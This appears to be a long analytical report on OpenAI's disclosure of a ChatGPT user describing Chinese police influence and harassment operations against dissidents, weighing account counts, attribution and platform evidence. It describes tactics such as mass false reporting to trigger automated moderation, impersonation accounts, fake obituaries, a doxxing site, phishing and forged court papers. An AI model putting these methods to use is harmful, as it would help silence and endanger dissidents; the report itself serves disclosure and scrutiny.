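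Both examples concern the search function of one platform. Posting on 200 platforms may have the same effect on a general search engine such as Google, but this is an inference, based on the fact that each additional site adds a page that could appear in a search for someone's name. The tactic should work better against many exiles than against a prime minister, because little else has been written about them. OpenAI did not report whether the unit's posts ranked highly in such searches.

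Nimmo and colleagues described how resilient the spraying made Spamouflage, but added that this may not have been the intention and that the operators may simply have had a production quota to meet. The user's update, with its tally of posts and platforms, and the poor quality of Spamouflage's work are both consistent with a quota. In September 2022, for example, its accounts were still announcing that Nancy Pelosi would visit Taiwan, though she had done so in August.

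### Newer counts

Platforms continue to find large numbers of Chinese accounts. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) lists 5,952 YouTube channels that the company removed between January and March. They belonged to a single network linked to China, which posted in Chinese and English about Chinese and US foreign affairs. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) adds 6,853 for April and May. The monthly figures in PPC Land's *Google terminates over 18,500 channels in Q3 2025 influence operations* add up to about 11,500 removals for the third quarter of 2025.

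These totals are much larger than the user's "thousands of accounts", but they measure removals over time. An operator who replaces each removed channel can add five to the count in a week without ever having more than one at a time. The monthly figures also fluctuate, rising from 1,096 in March 2026 to 5,090 in May. The network may have grown that quickly, or Google may have found a large batch at once.

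The largest recent figure comes from X, which said in August 2026 that it had identified about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported that about 200 of them, or 0.1 percent, had posted about AI and energy policy, which is weak support for that title. DiResta complains that politicians were already claiming that 200,000 Chinese accounts, rather than 200, were stirring up opposition to data centers. Anyone who assumes that the ChatGPT user's millions of posts appeared on foreign platforms makes the same error of attributing a whole operation's total to the part that affects foreigners.

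X did not say what the other 199,800 accounts had done, and they may have done very little. Zhang recalls that in 2019 Twitter named 936 accounts in an operation against the Hong Kong protests and suspended about 200,000 more, saying it did so before they became "substantially active". Including the additional accounts makes the operation more than 200 times larger. In 2020 Twitter described another network, with 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 that existed to amplify them.

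China ranks well behind Russia and Iran when networks are counted instead of accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says the company has removed 53 covert networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China since it began reporting, and none of the new cases it describes is Chinese. But in 2023 Meta estimated that Spamouflage was the largest known operation of its kind in the world.

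Researchers without access to platform records work on a much smaller scale. Graphika, a New York company that tracks online networks, found Spamouflage-linked accounts posing as American voters on X in October 2026. Tang (2026), in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, mentions about half a dozen. One had more than 200,000 followers and presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture. Graphika could not tell whether the original owner had sold the account, lost it to a hijacker or lost control of it in some other way, so researchers may not be able to establish who runs an account even after examining it closely.

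Among these figures, only Meta's from 2023 are linked to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Google and X attributed the activity they reported to China without saying who there was responsible. Adding the counts together therefore would not give the size of "cyber special operations".

### Why outsiders can't audit the totals

An investigator would need a list of the accounts to check the user's figures. OpenAI did not publish one and may never have received one from the user. Searching for known slogans and hashtags finds only posts that contain them and that platforms have not yet removed. Accounts of real people who follow the operation's directions are even harder to find, because they mostly look like other real people's accounts.

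Platforms can see IP addresses, login patterns and devices, which reveal when apparently separate accounts have one operator. But each company sees only its own site, and the user claimed to be on more than 300. Many of those are presumably small forums with no investigators.

For a few years, outside researchers could do part of this work. DiResta worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024, often using data from the platforms. Researchers could read the posts, look for the same material elsewhere and check whether anybody had responded. Sometimes they found that an alarming number of accounts had posted for months without a response. Then American politicians began to call such cooperation censorship, the observatory closed and X largely withdrew from information-sharing arrangements. DiResta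 has a personal stake in defending this work, but the platform does share less than it did. In 2022, Twitter gave researchers the posts of all six networks, whereas in 2026 X published little more than a number. Darren Linvill of Clemson University had to reconstruct some of the 2026 network's activity independently, and found that it had essentially no audience.

Outside researchers are less likely to be able to verify the millions of posts on Chinese networks, which make up at least 95 percent of the user's total. Chinese companies hold those records and are unlikely to help foreigners audit the police.

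### An older estimate of domestic posts

Political scientists King, Pan and Roberts (2017) estimated in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* that the Chinese government was fabricating about 448 million social media comments a year.

The researchers started from a leaked archive of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district in the southern province of Jiangxi. In many of the emails, commentators reported to the office on posts they had made, so this evidence, too, came from work reports. But this archive contained the posts themselves, nearly 44,000 of them from 2013 and 2014, so the researchers could read them, identify the accounts and see which government offices the writers worked for. They then extrapolated from the district to the whole country.

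Spread evenly over 31 provincial-level units, 448 million comments would be about 14 million per province per year. If the user's "millions" describes one province over a year, it is quite ordinary for Chinese propaganda. But the estimate is for the Chinese internet of more than a decade ago, and it assumes that one district is reasonably representative of the rest. A national total for operators based on one province would require a similar assumption.

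The posts also differed in purpose. King and colleagues found that the commentators avoided arguments with skeptics and mostly changed the subject. Harvard Gazette's *Behind China's viral curtain* explains that the aim was to distract people from topics connected with collective action, such as protests. The ChatGPT user described operators who also sought out critics of the Party and insulted them until they answered.

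## The catalogue of more than 100 tactics

According to OpenAI, the user mentioned over 100 tactics at different times, ostensibly for "end-to-end" campaigns to identify, pressure, disrupt and silence dissidents and other critics. One method in the status reports was to insult people until they answered.

A single document listing all the tactics may never have existed. OpenAI published neither a list nor an excerpt from one. It gave 11 examples in one paragraph and described others when discussing particular targets. A generous count of these gives about 25 distinct tactics, so the public knows nothing about roughly three-quarters of the total.

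### More than 100, or dozens?

Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI refers three times to "dozens" of tactics. This doesn't strictly contradict the larger figure, but "dozens" is an odd way to describe more than 100 tactics.

The most likely explanation is that the user mentioned more tactics than the police used. OpenAI wrote that the user "referenced" over 100, but that the operations "used" dozens. Some were apparently only ideas. For example, the status reports discussed the possibility of infiltrating Western platforms. But OpenAI isn't consistent about the distinction, because it introduces the figure of 100 in a passage about tactics the user claimed to have deployed.

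The total also depends on what counts as a single tactic. Fake accounts posting a fake obituary in bulk could be one tactic or two. OpenAI didn't explain how it reached either number, so "dozens" is the safer figure for what the user said the police did, and "over 100" is best kept for what the user mentioned.

### Five themes

OpenAI names five themes: manipulating narratives, amplifying or suppressing content, attacking critics' legitimacy, applying social and psychological pressure, and exploiting platforms. It lists the examples separately without saying which theme each belongs to, so matching them takes some guesswork. Several would fit more than one theme.

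For example, the user described flooding discussions critical of the Chinese Communist Party with pro-Party or irrelevant comments. Pro-Party comments might change what readers think, so they belong under manipulating narratives, as does creating websites and forums outside China. Irrelevant comments suppress criticism by making it harder to find. Operators also created fake accounts to spread material they wanted people to see.

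Attacks on legitimacy included negative stories and false claims about the Party's opponents. The user also mentioned stoking tensions within dissident communities, which probably belongs in this category, since exiles who suspect one another of being frauds or informers will find it hard to work together.

The category of social and psychological pressure includes trolling dissidents' posts, targeting their mental health and going after their families. One campaign targeted a pro-Taiwan X account, @xu96175836. The account's owner claimed that operators had used more than 50 fake accounts to post hostile comments about it and had also sent the owner terrorist images by direct message. Only the sender, the recipient and X can see direct messages, so the public posts alone would not show what may have been the nastier part of the campaign.

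Exploiting platforms means using a site's rules or features against a user, for instance by filing false complaints or creating accounts that impersonate them. Hacking into dissidents' livestreams probably also falls under this theme.

None of the five themes covers finding out who a critic is, although the campaigns were supposed to begin with that. OpenAI introduces the themes with "such as", so it may have left others out.

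Many of these methods were not new. OpenAI points out that in 2023 US prosecutors accused Chinese officers of hacking into livestreams, trying to recruit sympathetic influencers and publishing a dissident's private information. Prosecutors also alleged that the officers recruited a security engineer from at least one Western communications company. If that is true, infiltrating Western platforms is more plausible than it sounds.

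### The false death of Jie Lijian

The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs used in the rumor that Jie Lijian had died. In a passage that OpenAI quotes, Voice of America's Chinese service reported "mass-produced and widely reposted messages" that also included memorial photographs and mourning halls.

The X account that OpenAI found, the "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee", dates from July 2023, a month before the rumor spread. In China, a funeral committee is the formal body that arranges a prominent person's funeral, so the name would have made the announcement look more official. The account last posted in April 2024, about eight months after the rumor spread. Someone may have created the account to spread the rumor, or may have renamed an unused one from an existing stock.

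Voice of America found the rumor on the Chinese internet, whereas the Funeral Committee was on X, which China blocks. Jie's followers on X could see that he was still posting, so the lie probably didn't fool them for long. Friends or relatives in China would have had more trouble checking. But OpenAI doesn't report how Jie or his family reacted, and the user may simply have wanted to frighten him.

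The public record shows what looks like an organized campaign in August 2023, but not that the same people ran the posts in China and the account on X, or that either group worked for the police.

### Three names and one scandal

Wang Dan, a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests, had previously been accused of sexual abuse. According to the user, operators then invented a series of claims linking Wang and two other dissidents to the scandal. The user said this was the work of the public security services, as the police are usually called in China.

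If the user's account is right, the police took an existing accusation against Wang and attached other people to it. This can be more convincing than a wholly invented scandal, because a reader who looks up the story will find genuine coverage of the accusation and may assume that the rest is true as well. It also harms two people who might otherwise not have been involved.

OpenAI searched for the three names together and found posts on blogs, Reddit, YouTube, Tumblr, Behance (a site where designers show their work) and other platforms. The posts seem to have begun around mid-2023. Their language was sensational, and often homophobic and pornographic.

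OpenAI notes that this content always used the three names together, but a search for all three names will mostly return pages that contain all three. The better evidence is that these pages appeared on so many unrelated sites with the same scandal attached. Fame alone could explain why three dissidents often appear together in news stories, but not why they appear together in pornographic posts on a site for designers.

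OpenAI did not name the other two dissidents, so outsiders can't repeat the search. It may have wanted to avoid spreading the smear, which would be reasonable. It also did not say how many posts it found, or connect any of the accounts that posted them to the police.

### A website for exposing dissidents

The user described the website revealscum[.]com, the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", as a way to put psychological pressure on the dissidents whose details it published. The name is also an insult. Because of the Japanese occupation in the 1930s and 1940s, calling someone "pro-Japan" in China can come close to calling them a traitor.

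A site like this can do harm even with few visitors. The people on it know that their details are public, and they can't tell who has copied them or what a stranger might do with them. A low view count, which is a good reason to dismiss a meme about a politician, is much less reassuring when the content is somebody's home address. (OpenAI did not say what kind of information the site contained.)

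The attribution is stronger here than for the fake obituary or the posts about Wang, because OpenAI had already linked the site to Spamouflage, the network that Meta traced to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. But it depends on two companies' judgements, either of which could be wrong, and a network as large as Spamouflage may have had more than one operator.

OpenAI examined the site but did not say whether it listed more than 20 people, as the user had claimed. A match would have been further evidence that the user knew more about the project than its logo.

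### Teacher Li

Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", is an artist living in Milan. China Heritage's *Xi Jinping's Empire of Tedium* describes Li's X account as a popular independent clearing house for news from inside China. People in China who can't publish something themselves can reach a large audience through Li, so discrediting or exhausting Li could cut off many sources at once.

OpenAI reports only that the user described attacks on Safeguard Defenders, a human-rights group, and efforts to harass Li's account. It gives none of the details that make the other cases possible to check, such as a date or an unusual phrase. Any hostile reply to Li would fit a claim this broad, and an account so critical of the Chinese government must receive many from people acting on their own.

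The nine replies from January 2025 came from the account that later joined the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. One meme labeled Safeguard Defenders' research director, Dinah Gardner, a spy, and showed one hand marked "Defender" next to another marked "1450", Taiwanese slang for paid online commentators. Another put a photograph of the group's founder, Peter Dahlin, beside an image of the killing of George Floyd, with a sarcastic caption about America's protection of human rights.

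Dahlin was a deliberate choice. State television had broadcast his scripted confession in January 2016, while he was in Chinese custody. The meme about Floyd fits an order, attributed by US prosecutors to the police's 912 group, to exploit the anniversary of his death. But Floyd's killing is such a common subject in Chinese criticism of the United States that the match is weak evidence of a connection.

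OpenAI also notes that earlier public reports had tied Chinese police to campaigns against both targets. For Li, it links to a March 2024 CNN article on police questioning his followers. The article is good evidence that the police were interested in Li, but it doesn't identify who wrote the insults on X.

Other people have also tried to attack Li. The operators of the data center campaign described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), who probably worked for a private company, asked ChatGPT for publicly available information about Li and for insults. Even if investigators could show that an attack on Li was organized, they would still have to identify the organization behind it.

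Li's team had no such doubts. In the *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote, "This is not an ordinary hacker group or spontaneous online mob". The evidence of coordination supports that claim. But they also presented OpenAI's report as confirmation that the Party had been using AI for cyberattacks and online harassment for years, which goes well beyond its findings. The user claimed that teams in one province had experimented with Chinese AI models, but a fake obituary, a website full of personal details and a false story about a sex scandal require no AI.

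### What Safeguard Defenders recorded

The most detailed account by a target is Safeguard Defenders (2023), published in May 2023, nearly three years before OpenAI's report. In September 2022, the group had published *110 Overseas*, which revealed that Chinese police were operating "service stations" in other countries. The harassment began shortly afterwards. The account includes tactics from all five of OpenAI's themes.

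Much of the activity consisted of flooding sites with the same text. The phrase "Chinese Transnational Policing Gone Wild Safeguard Defenders 110 Overseas" began appearing on social media, blogs and forums, usually with a badly written two-page defense of the Party's position. Most of the videos were recordings of that text, often less than a minute long. On the audio-sharing site SoundCloud, Safeguard Defenders found 57 tracks of background music with the same text in their descriptions. Since few people would choose to get their news this way, the group thought the main aim was to make its own reports harder to find.

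The group tracked the flood by searching Google for the exact phrase.

| Date of search | Results |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | 38,700 |
| 3 December 2022 | 9,050 |
| 7 March 2023 | 20,400 |
| 4 May 2023 | 9,130 |

Google's result counts are rough estimates, but their rises and falls fit what the group saw on the platforms, where posts disappeared and new copies replaced them. The group did not know whether the platforms or the posters were deleting them. Safeguard Defenders estimated the total at tens of thousands of posts and videos, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. The lower estimate is plausible given the November search, but the higher one depends on how many copies appeared and were deleted between searches, which nobody recorded.

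On 7 March, the group also found that users had uploaded 16 videos with the phrase to YouTube in the previous 24 hours, nine of them in the hour ending at 5:22 p.m. Beijing time. This timing would fit an office worker finishing a daily quota, but a single observation can't establish a pattern.

Other attacks targeted the group's reputation. After it published a report in early 2022 on how Beijing forces fugitives to return to China, a campaign claimed that it protected criminals and might itself be corrupt. Some of the wording came from state media. Hu Xijin, then editor of the Party newspaper Global Times, had made a video accusing the group of "lying through its teeth", and in late 2022 the video's title began to appear on large numbers of fake posts. Hundreds of fake accounts also replied to the group's tweets with extracts from about 30 longer texts, most of which someone had posted on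 obscure blogs and forums.

The group's staff received much of the rest in private. Some emails hinted that the senders had the staff under surveillance, and others threatened sexual abuse. Senders of phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or other access, impersonated people the staff might trust, such as the Australian senator James Paterson. People pretending to be human-rights defenders in need of help sent nearly a hundred emails on some days, in bursts about half an hour apart. This last tactic seems particularly well suited to a human-rights group, which can't ignore requests for help. The more fake requests it has to read, the more likely it is to miss a real one.

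Dozens, and at times hundreds, of accounts impersonated the group on Twitter, and the mass posting also affected what users could find there.

This account is valuable because it predates OpenAI's findings and so could not have been written to fit them. It shows that one organization faced flooding, smears, threats and impersonation over the same few months, much as the user later described. It is weaker evidence of who was responsible. Safeguard Defenders wrote that there was "no way to know" whether the campaign had state backing, although it suspected the state and thought the scale and uniformity pointed to a single body in charge. Meta published its attribution of Spamouflage three months later, and OpenAI cites Meta's report as evidence tying Chinese police to attacks on the group.

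Safeguard Defenders and Li are also not entirely independent of each other. The group published an investigation into the attacks on Li in May 2024, and Li quoted its work in January 2025. Each has good reason to believe the other, and their supporters probably overlap.

### When a target suspects the wrong people

Safeguard Defenders was right to be cautious. Su Yutong, an activist who also reports for the US-funded news service Radio Free Asia, told Congress in 2024 that the Chinese government had harassed her for more than a decade. She received death and rape threats, and fake sex advertisements brought men to her door. When she became a target of bomb threats, she naturally suspected Beijing again.

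According to NPR's *Bomb threats shadowed international reporters who covered Chinese celebrity dissident* (2025), Su first suspected the Chinese government but changed her mind after reading NPR's earlier investigation of a dissident who had appeared in 19 of her stories. She now believes the dissident tricked her. Vlaskamp, another target of the threats, had also suspected the Chinese government at first.

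None of this casts doubt on Su's other experiences, but it shows why an attack's resemblance to police tactics doesn't prove that the police carried it out. Attribution gets harder as more of these tactics become public, because anyone with a grudge against an exile can copy one and expect the exile to blame Beijing.

### How standard were the procedures?

OpenAI calls the tactics a "playbook" in a passage about what the evidence suggests, and does not attribute the word to the user. The evidence does not show that the police have a manual with five chapters.

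The themes would be better evidence if the police had devised them, but OpenAI writes only that the tactics "were sorted by broad themes" and doesn't say who sorted them. It could have been the user, the user's superiors or an OpenAI investigator. Later in the report, OpenAI divides the operations' activities differently, into profiling targets, posting and amplifying content, working with influencers, censoring comments and shaping the international information landscape. An official classification would presumably have appeared in the same form both times.

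The evidence better supports the idea that operators reused methods they already knew. OpenAI found accounts impersonating Hui Bo, Li and Cai Xia, a former professor at the Party's main training school, and Safeguard Defenders had also complained of impersonation. Spamouflage used mass posting against many targets. At least one police unit, the 912 group, allegedly gave new members written guides to registering accounts and posting from them. Those guides explained how to use the tools, but would not have helped an officer decide when to fake a dissident's death.

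Paperwork alone is not evidence of standard procedures either. OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes other accounts from China that generated posts criticizing a Taiwanese influencer and drafted internal performance reviews. One user said they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, a Party body that is not part of the police. Different Chinese bureaucracies may document their influence operations simply because they routinely document their work.

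The user's reports suggest that operators shared a large repertoire of tactics and added to it as they worked. In one report, the user quoted a security official as saying that operators had not completed an attempt to get a social media account taken down with forged US county court documents, but that the attempt showed potential. Nothing OpenAI has published sets out which tactics to try first, who must approve them or when to stop, as a real procedure would.

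## Turning platform rules and search against dissidents

Several of the user's tactics relied on a social media company to silence dissidents. To get a dissident's account removed from X, an operator has to convince the company that the dissident broke its rules.

Large platforms receive far more complaints than their staff can read, so software does much of the sorting. It relies on measurable signals, such as how many people complained and whether they attached evidence. These are usually sensible, since a post that a thousand people report often has something wrong with it. But the number of complaints means little if one office controls most of the accounts that complain. Platforms can't ignore mass complaints, because people facing real harassment depend on the same reporting system.

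Some of the best figures on organized complaints come from inside China. *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?* (Zhang 2024) describes a district internet office whose mass reporting removed 286 of 301 targeted posts in a week, or 95 percent. The office was not a police unit, and it complained to Chinese platforms, whose rules ban much of what officials dislike, so X would probably remove far fewer posts. Even the Chinese platforms came to give less weight to accounts that complained too often. Still, the study makes the ChatGPT user's claims more believable, because it shows that mass complaints were already routine work in at least one Chinese government office.

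Private sellers offer the same service. According to Sixth Tone's *Scammers Are Targeting China's Content Creators for Ransoms* (2026), some sellers of "account-striking", or mass false reports, boast of earning over 50,000 yuan ($7,400) a month. They mostly target short-video creators, who have to pay to stop the complaints. A police unit could therefore learn the technique easily or hire someone who knows it, and so could anyone else with a grudge against a dissident.

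### Hui Bo

The user gave the most detail about Hui Bo, a dissident who posts on X as @huikezhen. According to the user, operators posted abusive replies to Hui's tweets, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints that his replies broke X's rules, hoping to trigger the platform's automated systems. The user claimed that X had restricted Hui's account as a result. The dozens of lookalike accounts, meant to displace Hui in searches, were supposedly part of the same campaign.

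The provocation could have made some of the complaints accurate. A moderator who checks an invented violation should find nothing, but some of Hui's real replies may have been rude enough to break a rule. A moderator who saw only the reported reply would not know what had provoked it.

When OpenAI looked at Hui's X account on 29 November 2025, visitors had to click through a warning from X to see his profile, which had a blue checkmark and 11,055 followers. A search for his name in Chinese returned accounts using his name and picture, and none of the top results was his real account. Some of the fakes also gave an email address and a phone number that Hui's own profile did not. OpenAI thought this might be further harassment but didn't say whether the details were his. If they were, the fakes were exposing private information; otherwise, people trying to reach Hui may have written to a stranger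 or to the operators.

Both results the user boasted about were therefore visible. The lookalikes are the stronger match, because someone must have made them deliberately and they had the effect the user described. But they do not show who made them. Impersonation is a common problem for China's critics. New Lines Magazine's *Critics of Beijing face increasing impersonation attacks* describes how the satirical artist Badiucao found a string of accounts posing as him on X, days after a Warsaw gallery opened his exhibition despite the Chinese Embassy's calls to cancel it.

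The restriction is weaker evidence. OpenAI could not confirm "whether and how any such abusive reports were actually sent", and an account can end up behind a warning for many reasons, including mistakes by X's software. In March 2026, a faulty spam filter wrongly flagged some accounts for about 12 hours, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Roboin's *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* (2026) reports suspensions around the world, including of people who said they had only browsed, liked or reposted. That error came too late to explain the restriction on Hui's account, but an earlier one could explain it.

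X also uses such warnings on accounts it suspects of misbehaving. Balbedina, writing for the Philippine outlet PressOne.PH, found 25 accounts with Chinese usernames that had posted a screenshot from a debunked video of President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. at the same time. X temporarily restricted the accounts and showed visitors a warning about unusual activity before they could continue. If Hui answered many hostile replies in a short time, his account may have looked unusual too. In that case, the operation could have caused the restriction even if X ignored every complaint.

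The operation may equally have had nothing to do with the restriction. Hui has ordinary opponents who could have reported him, and X may have objected to something he wrote without anyone complaining. The user could also have noticed the warning and taken credit for it. OpenAI did not date the user's claim or the start of the restriction, so it isn't clear that the complaints came first.

It would have helped if OpenAI had checked how many similar dissidents whom the user never mentioned had also been restricted by X. Hui's restriction would be striking if X had restricted only two out of 100, but very weak evidence for the user's explanation if it had restricted 40. Without that comparison, the explanation is plausible and also accounts for the lookalikes, but the cause of the restriction remains unproven.

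The restriction and the lookalikes may also have reinforced each other. If X ranks restricted accounts lower in search, a few fakes would have been enough to displace Hui's account.

### Threats, screenshots and court papers

The campaign against the pro-Taiwan X account @xu96175836 sounds nastier, though the details come from one of the user's updates, not from the account's owner. Besides the terrorist images and the hostile comments from over 50 fake accounts, the operators filed false reports, according to the update. The operators claimed to have thousands of accounts, but even 50 would look like a lot of people to the one person they targeted.

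OpenAI did not match any of this to visible activity, although at least the hostile comments would have been public. X may have deleted those comments. The account was still active on 30 November 2025, so the complaints had not gotten it permanently removed by then.

On one occasion, the user suggested that some false reports had included AI-generated "screenshots" as evidence. Business Insider's *The Chinese government's ChatGPT account revealed a global operation to silence dissidents* exaggerated this, saying that according to OpenAI, "many" of the false reports included such images. OpenAI wrote "some", and was relaying the user's suggestion. OpenAI did not publish an image, name the model used to make it or say which dissident it concerned.

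People could fake screenshots long before AI image generators existed, so AI mainly makes this faster. A screenshot of a post on X should be poor evidence to X, which can check its own records. It would be more persuasive if nobody checked, and the user's approach depended on complaints receiving little scrutiny.

The forged US county court papers were a different kind of attempt, because a court order puts a company under legal pressure. According to the security official whom the user quoted, a platform received the papers, but the operators never finished the attempt. It is unclear what remained to be done. Perhaps the platform asked questions that the operators could not answer.

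This claim is third-hand. An official told the user, who wrote it down, and OpenAI paraphrased the user's account. OpenAI did not name the county, the platform or the target. It described one attempt, without saying whether the attempt succeeded. CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, reported that the operators wanted to remove a dissident's account, whereas Business Insider wrote of "instances" in which they tried to remove posts. An obvious weakness of the tactic is that anyone who knew the county could ask the court whether the documents were genuine.

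The Verge Today (2021) quotes a researcher, Grossman, on false copyright claims that led Twitter to suspend the accounts of two activists critical of Tanzania's government. Twitter later reinstated both accounts. The case is not evidence of what Chinese police did, but it shows that bad-faith complaints can get accounts suspended temporarily. The activists also risked exposing whoever had given them the material if they contested the claims.

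### Fake dissidents on Bluesky

The user wrote that cyber special operations teams had also created accounts on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, to impersonate leading dissidents. The stated purpose was to do this before the dissidents joined. If someone like Hui joined later, he would find several accounts already using his name, and his followers would have trouble telling which was real.

OpenAI searched Bluesky by hand and found five accounts that appeared to impersonate Hui. A public tool for checking join dates showed that all five joined on 5 December 2024. OpenAI also found smaller batches of accounts impersonating Li Ying ("Teacher Li") and Cai Xia, the former Party school professor.

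Impostor accounts were common on Bluesky at the time. For Indicator's *44 of the top 100 Bluesky accounts have a duplicate*, Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech searched for impostors of the 100 most-followed named individuals in late November 2024 and found at least one for 44 of them. An impostor is therefore weak evidence of a state operation, though five impostors of the same person created on the same day are much better evidence of a single creator. An ordinary scammer would also presumably prefer to impersonate someone with more followers than Hui, who had about 11,000 on X.

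The shared creation date does not show who created the accounts. The accounts also may not have posed as Hui from the start, because a user can change an account's name and picture later. OpenAI gave no creation dates for the lookalikes on X, so it is unclear whether someone made those in a batch too.

Impersonating Li could be especially harmful because some of Li's sources in China might mistakenly send their news to a fake account. OpenAI did not report that this had happened.

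Bluesky was already trying to deal with impersonators when these accounts appeared. ABC News' *Bluesky finds with growth comes growing pains* reported in December 2024 that the company had removed around two-thirds of the duplicates Mantzarlis first detected, quadrupled its moderation team and introduced a new system to detect impersonation. The five accounts impersonating Hui apparently stayed online despite these measures, since OpenAI could still find them when it investigated the user's claims. Mantzarlis had looked at the most popular accounts, and fake accounts of a dissident who may not even have joined the site are much easier to overlook.

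### What X has said and done

X's *Report impersonation accounts* states that the company may permanently suspend accounts that deceptively pose as someone else. Anyone can report such an account, even without an X account, and X promises to investigate valid reports. The accounts impersonating Hui were still at the top of the search results on 29 November 2025. Perhaps nobody had reported them, or X had removed earlier ones and the operators had replaced them. OpenAI's report does not include a response from X about these accounts or Hui's restriction.

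X has been more open about search. Nikita Bier accused the Chinese government of flooding X's search results with pornography, in reply to users who had complained that searching in Chinese had become impossible. According to Domino Theory's *X says China floods site with porn to drown out unrest*, he added that the accounts responsible dated from before X tightened its sign-up process. The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* criticized the "remarkable casualness" of such a serious allegation.

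The spam is easy to document. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) reproduces the results of two searches for "Beijing" in Chinese. The first, from the protests against China's zero-COVID policy in December 2022, includes an advertisement for sports betting. In the second, from 24 May 2024, the top result is an advertisement for sexual services. The second search suggests that commercial spam may be a constant problem, which makes it harder to tell whether a government adds more during protests.

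Looking back at old posts doesn't solve this. Stanford FSI's *Content Moderation Survivor Bias* explains that a platform keeps deleting spam, so most of the spam found in a later search is from the last few days. An ordinary week can then look like the start of a sudden flood. The same bias affects the search for Hui's name, which could find only the fakes X had not yet removed.

X has also been slow to act on complaints that seem justified. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF 2026) describes deepfake posts that portrayed Apple Ni, a Chinese activist based in Britain, as a promiscuous drug user. She complained several times, but X found no violation. It suspended the account responsible only after The Guardian asked its press office about the case. If the ChatGPT user's claims about Hui are true, X made the opposite mistake in that case by acting against a target of harassment.

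Attackers can also exploit the fear of losing an account. *Chinese human rights defenders targeted*, from the group Human Rights in China, describes how someone using the name "Help X" wrote to the activist Xiang Li in August 2024 about a tweet supposedly under review. The message was part of a phishing campaign against hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, most of them belonging to Chinese dissidents. The hackers could post from the accounts they captured and read their private messages. People who are used to unexplained warnings from X may be more likely to believe a fake one.

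### Evidence that only the platforms hold

The records that would explain Hui's restriction and the lookalikes are mostly inside the companies.

| The user's claim | Record that would test it | What the record would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Operators filed thousands of complaints about Hui's replies | X's log of complaints | Whether the complaints exist, when they arrived and whether connected accounts sent them |
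| The complaints led X to restrict Hui | X's record of its decision | Which rule or automatic signal was responsible, and whether a person reviewed it |
| Over 50 fake accounts harassed @xu96175836 | Login data and direct messages | Whether the senders shared devices or connections, and what they sent |
| Operators created the fake dissidents | Registration data from X and Bluesky | Whether the same people were behind the fakes on both sites |
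| Operators presented forged court papers | The platform's file of legal requests | Whether the papers exist, which court they named and whose account they concerned |

The targets also have some of this evidence. Hui could publish any notice he received from X, and the owner of @xu96175836 could publish the direct messages, but neither can see who filed a complaint.

X has good reason not to publish its complaint logs in full, because they name people who reported real abuse, including dissidents who reported trolls. A count of the complaints against Hui, with dates and the number that came from connected accounts, would reveal far less and still answer most of the question. The data sets Twitter once gave researchers would not have been enough, because they contained the removed accounts' posts but not the complaints those accounts had filed.

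OpenAI has the other half of the evidence because it knows when the user described the campaign against Hui. X could check whether complaints rose at about that time. OpenAI did not say whether it had shared this information with X. A perfect match would show that the user knew about complaints that no outsider could see, but it would not identify a particular police unit, since operators can hide their locations.

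A lawsuit could force a platform to produce such records. In January 2026, The Independent reported that Chen Pokong, a veteran democracy activist living in New York, was suing X for more than $2 million. X suspended his account, which had 150,000 followers, in February 2023. Chen says that the notice cited no post or specific rule, and that X immediately rejected each appeal with the same automated message. In the suit, he suggests that "coordinated inauthentic reporting" by the CCP and its proxies may have influenced the suspension, but this has not been established. X did not respond to The Independent's request for comment. Its records could show whether there were any such reports. However, US law gives platforms broad protection for decisions about what they host, and courts often dismiss cases like this before a company has to hand over any records.

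## Joining online harassment to police action offline

Anyone with enough fake accounts can flood X with complaints about a dissident, but the police can also find the dissident's parents, visit them at home and take them in for questioning. According to OpenAI, the user repeatedly said it was important to combine online and offline operations, especially against critics living in China.

Police powers make online threats more effective. If the police really do question exiles' relatives, an exile will find it much harder to dismiss an anonymous message about their parents as the work of a stranger with a grudge, because they have no safe way to check whether the sender is bluffing. A few real visits could therefore make many online threats believable. Online harassment can also help the police, for example if an argument with a fake account leads a critic to mention a hometown or a friend's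 name.

None of the offline cases the user claimed has been matched to outside evidence. OpenAI considered them beyond the scope of open-source investigation, and it published no names, towns or dates that would let others look for them.

### The user's cases inside China

In the most serious case, the user described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. China blocks X, so anyone posting from inside the country has to get around the block, and the police must have had some reason to connect the account with her. They could have used an informer, a search of her phone or a hacked account. OpenAI doesn't report how they made the connection, whether she had written the tweet or what happened to her afterwards.

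Complaints could at most have led X to remove the tweet or the account, and the user could then have opened a new account. An arrest can stop someone from posting at all, and it may frighten friends who hear about it.

The closest independent parallel is the police questioning of Li Ying's followers on X, which CNN reported in March 2024. Following an account is a much smaller act than posting a political opinion, so if police question people for following, an arrest for posting is easy to believe. The questioning may also help explain the user's claim that dissidents had lost followers, since a follower in China has far more reason to leave after hearing from the police than after reading insults from strangers. But there is no public evidence that the officers who questioned Li's followers worked with the people running fake accounts.

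The user also described ways for officers to pressure a suspect. They might lie about the person to a landlord or employer, or display posters in the person's hometown. "Might" is OpenAI's word, and it suggests that police could use these methods, not necessarily that they had used them on a particular person.

The method would take police little effort. An officer could speak to a suspect's landlord without the paperwork that a criminal charge requires, and the conversation may leave no record. The officer would not have to ask for an eviction, since many landlords would rather lose a tenant than have trouble with the police. The suspect could then lose a home or a job without learning what the accusation was or having a chance to answer it.

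### From the street to the screen

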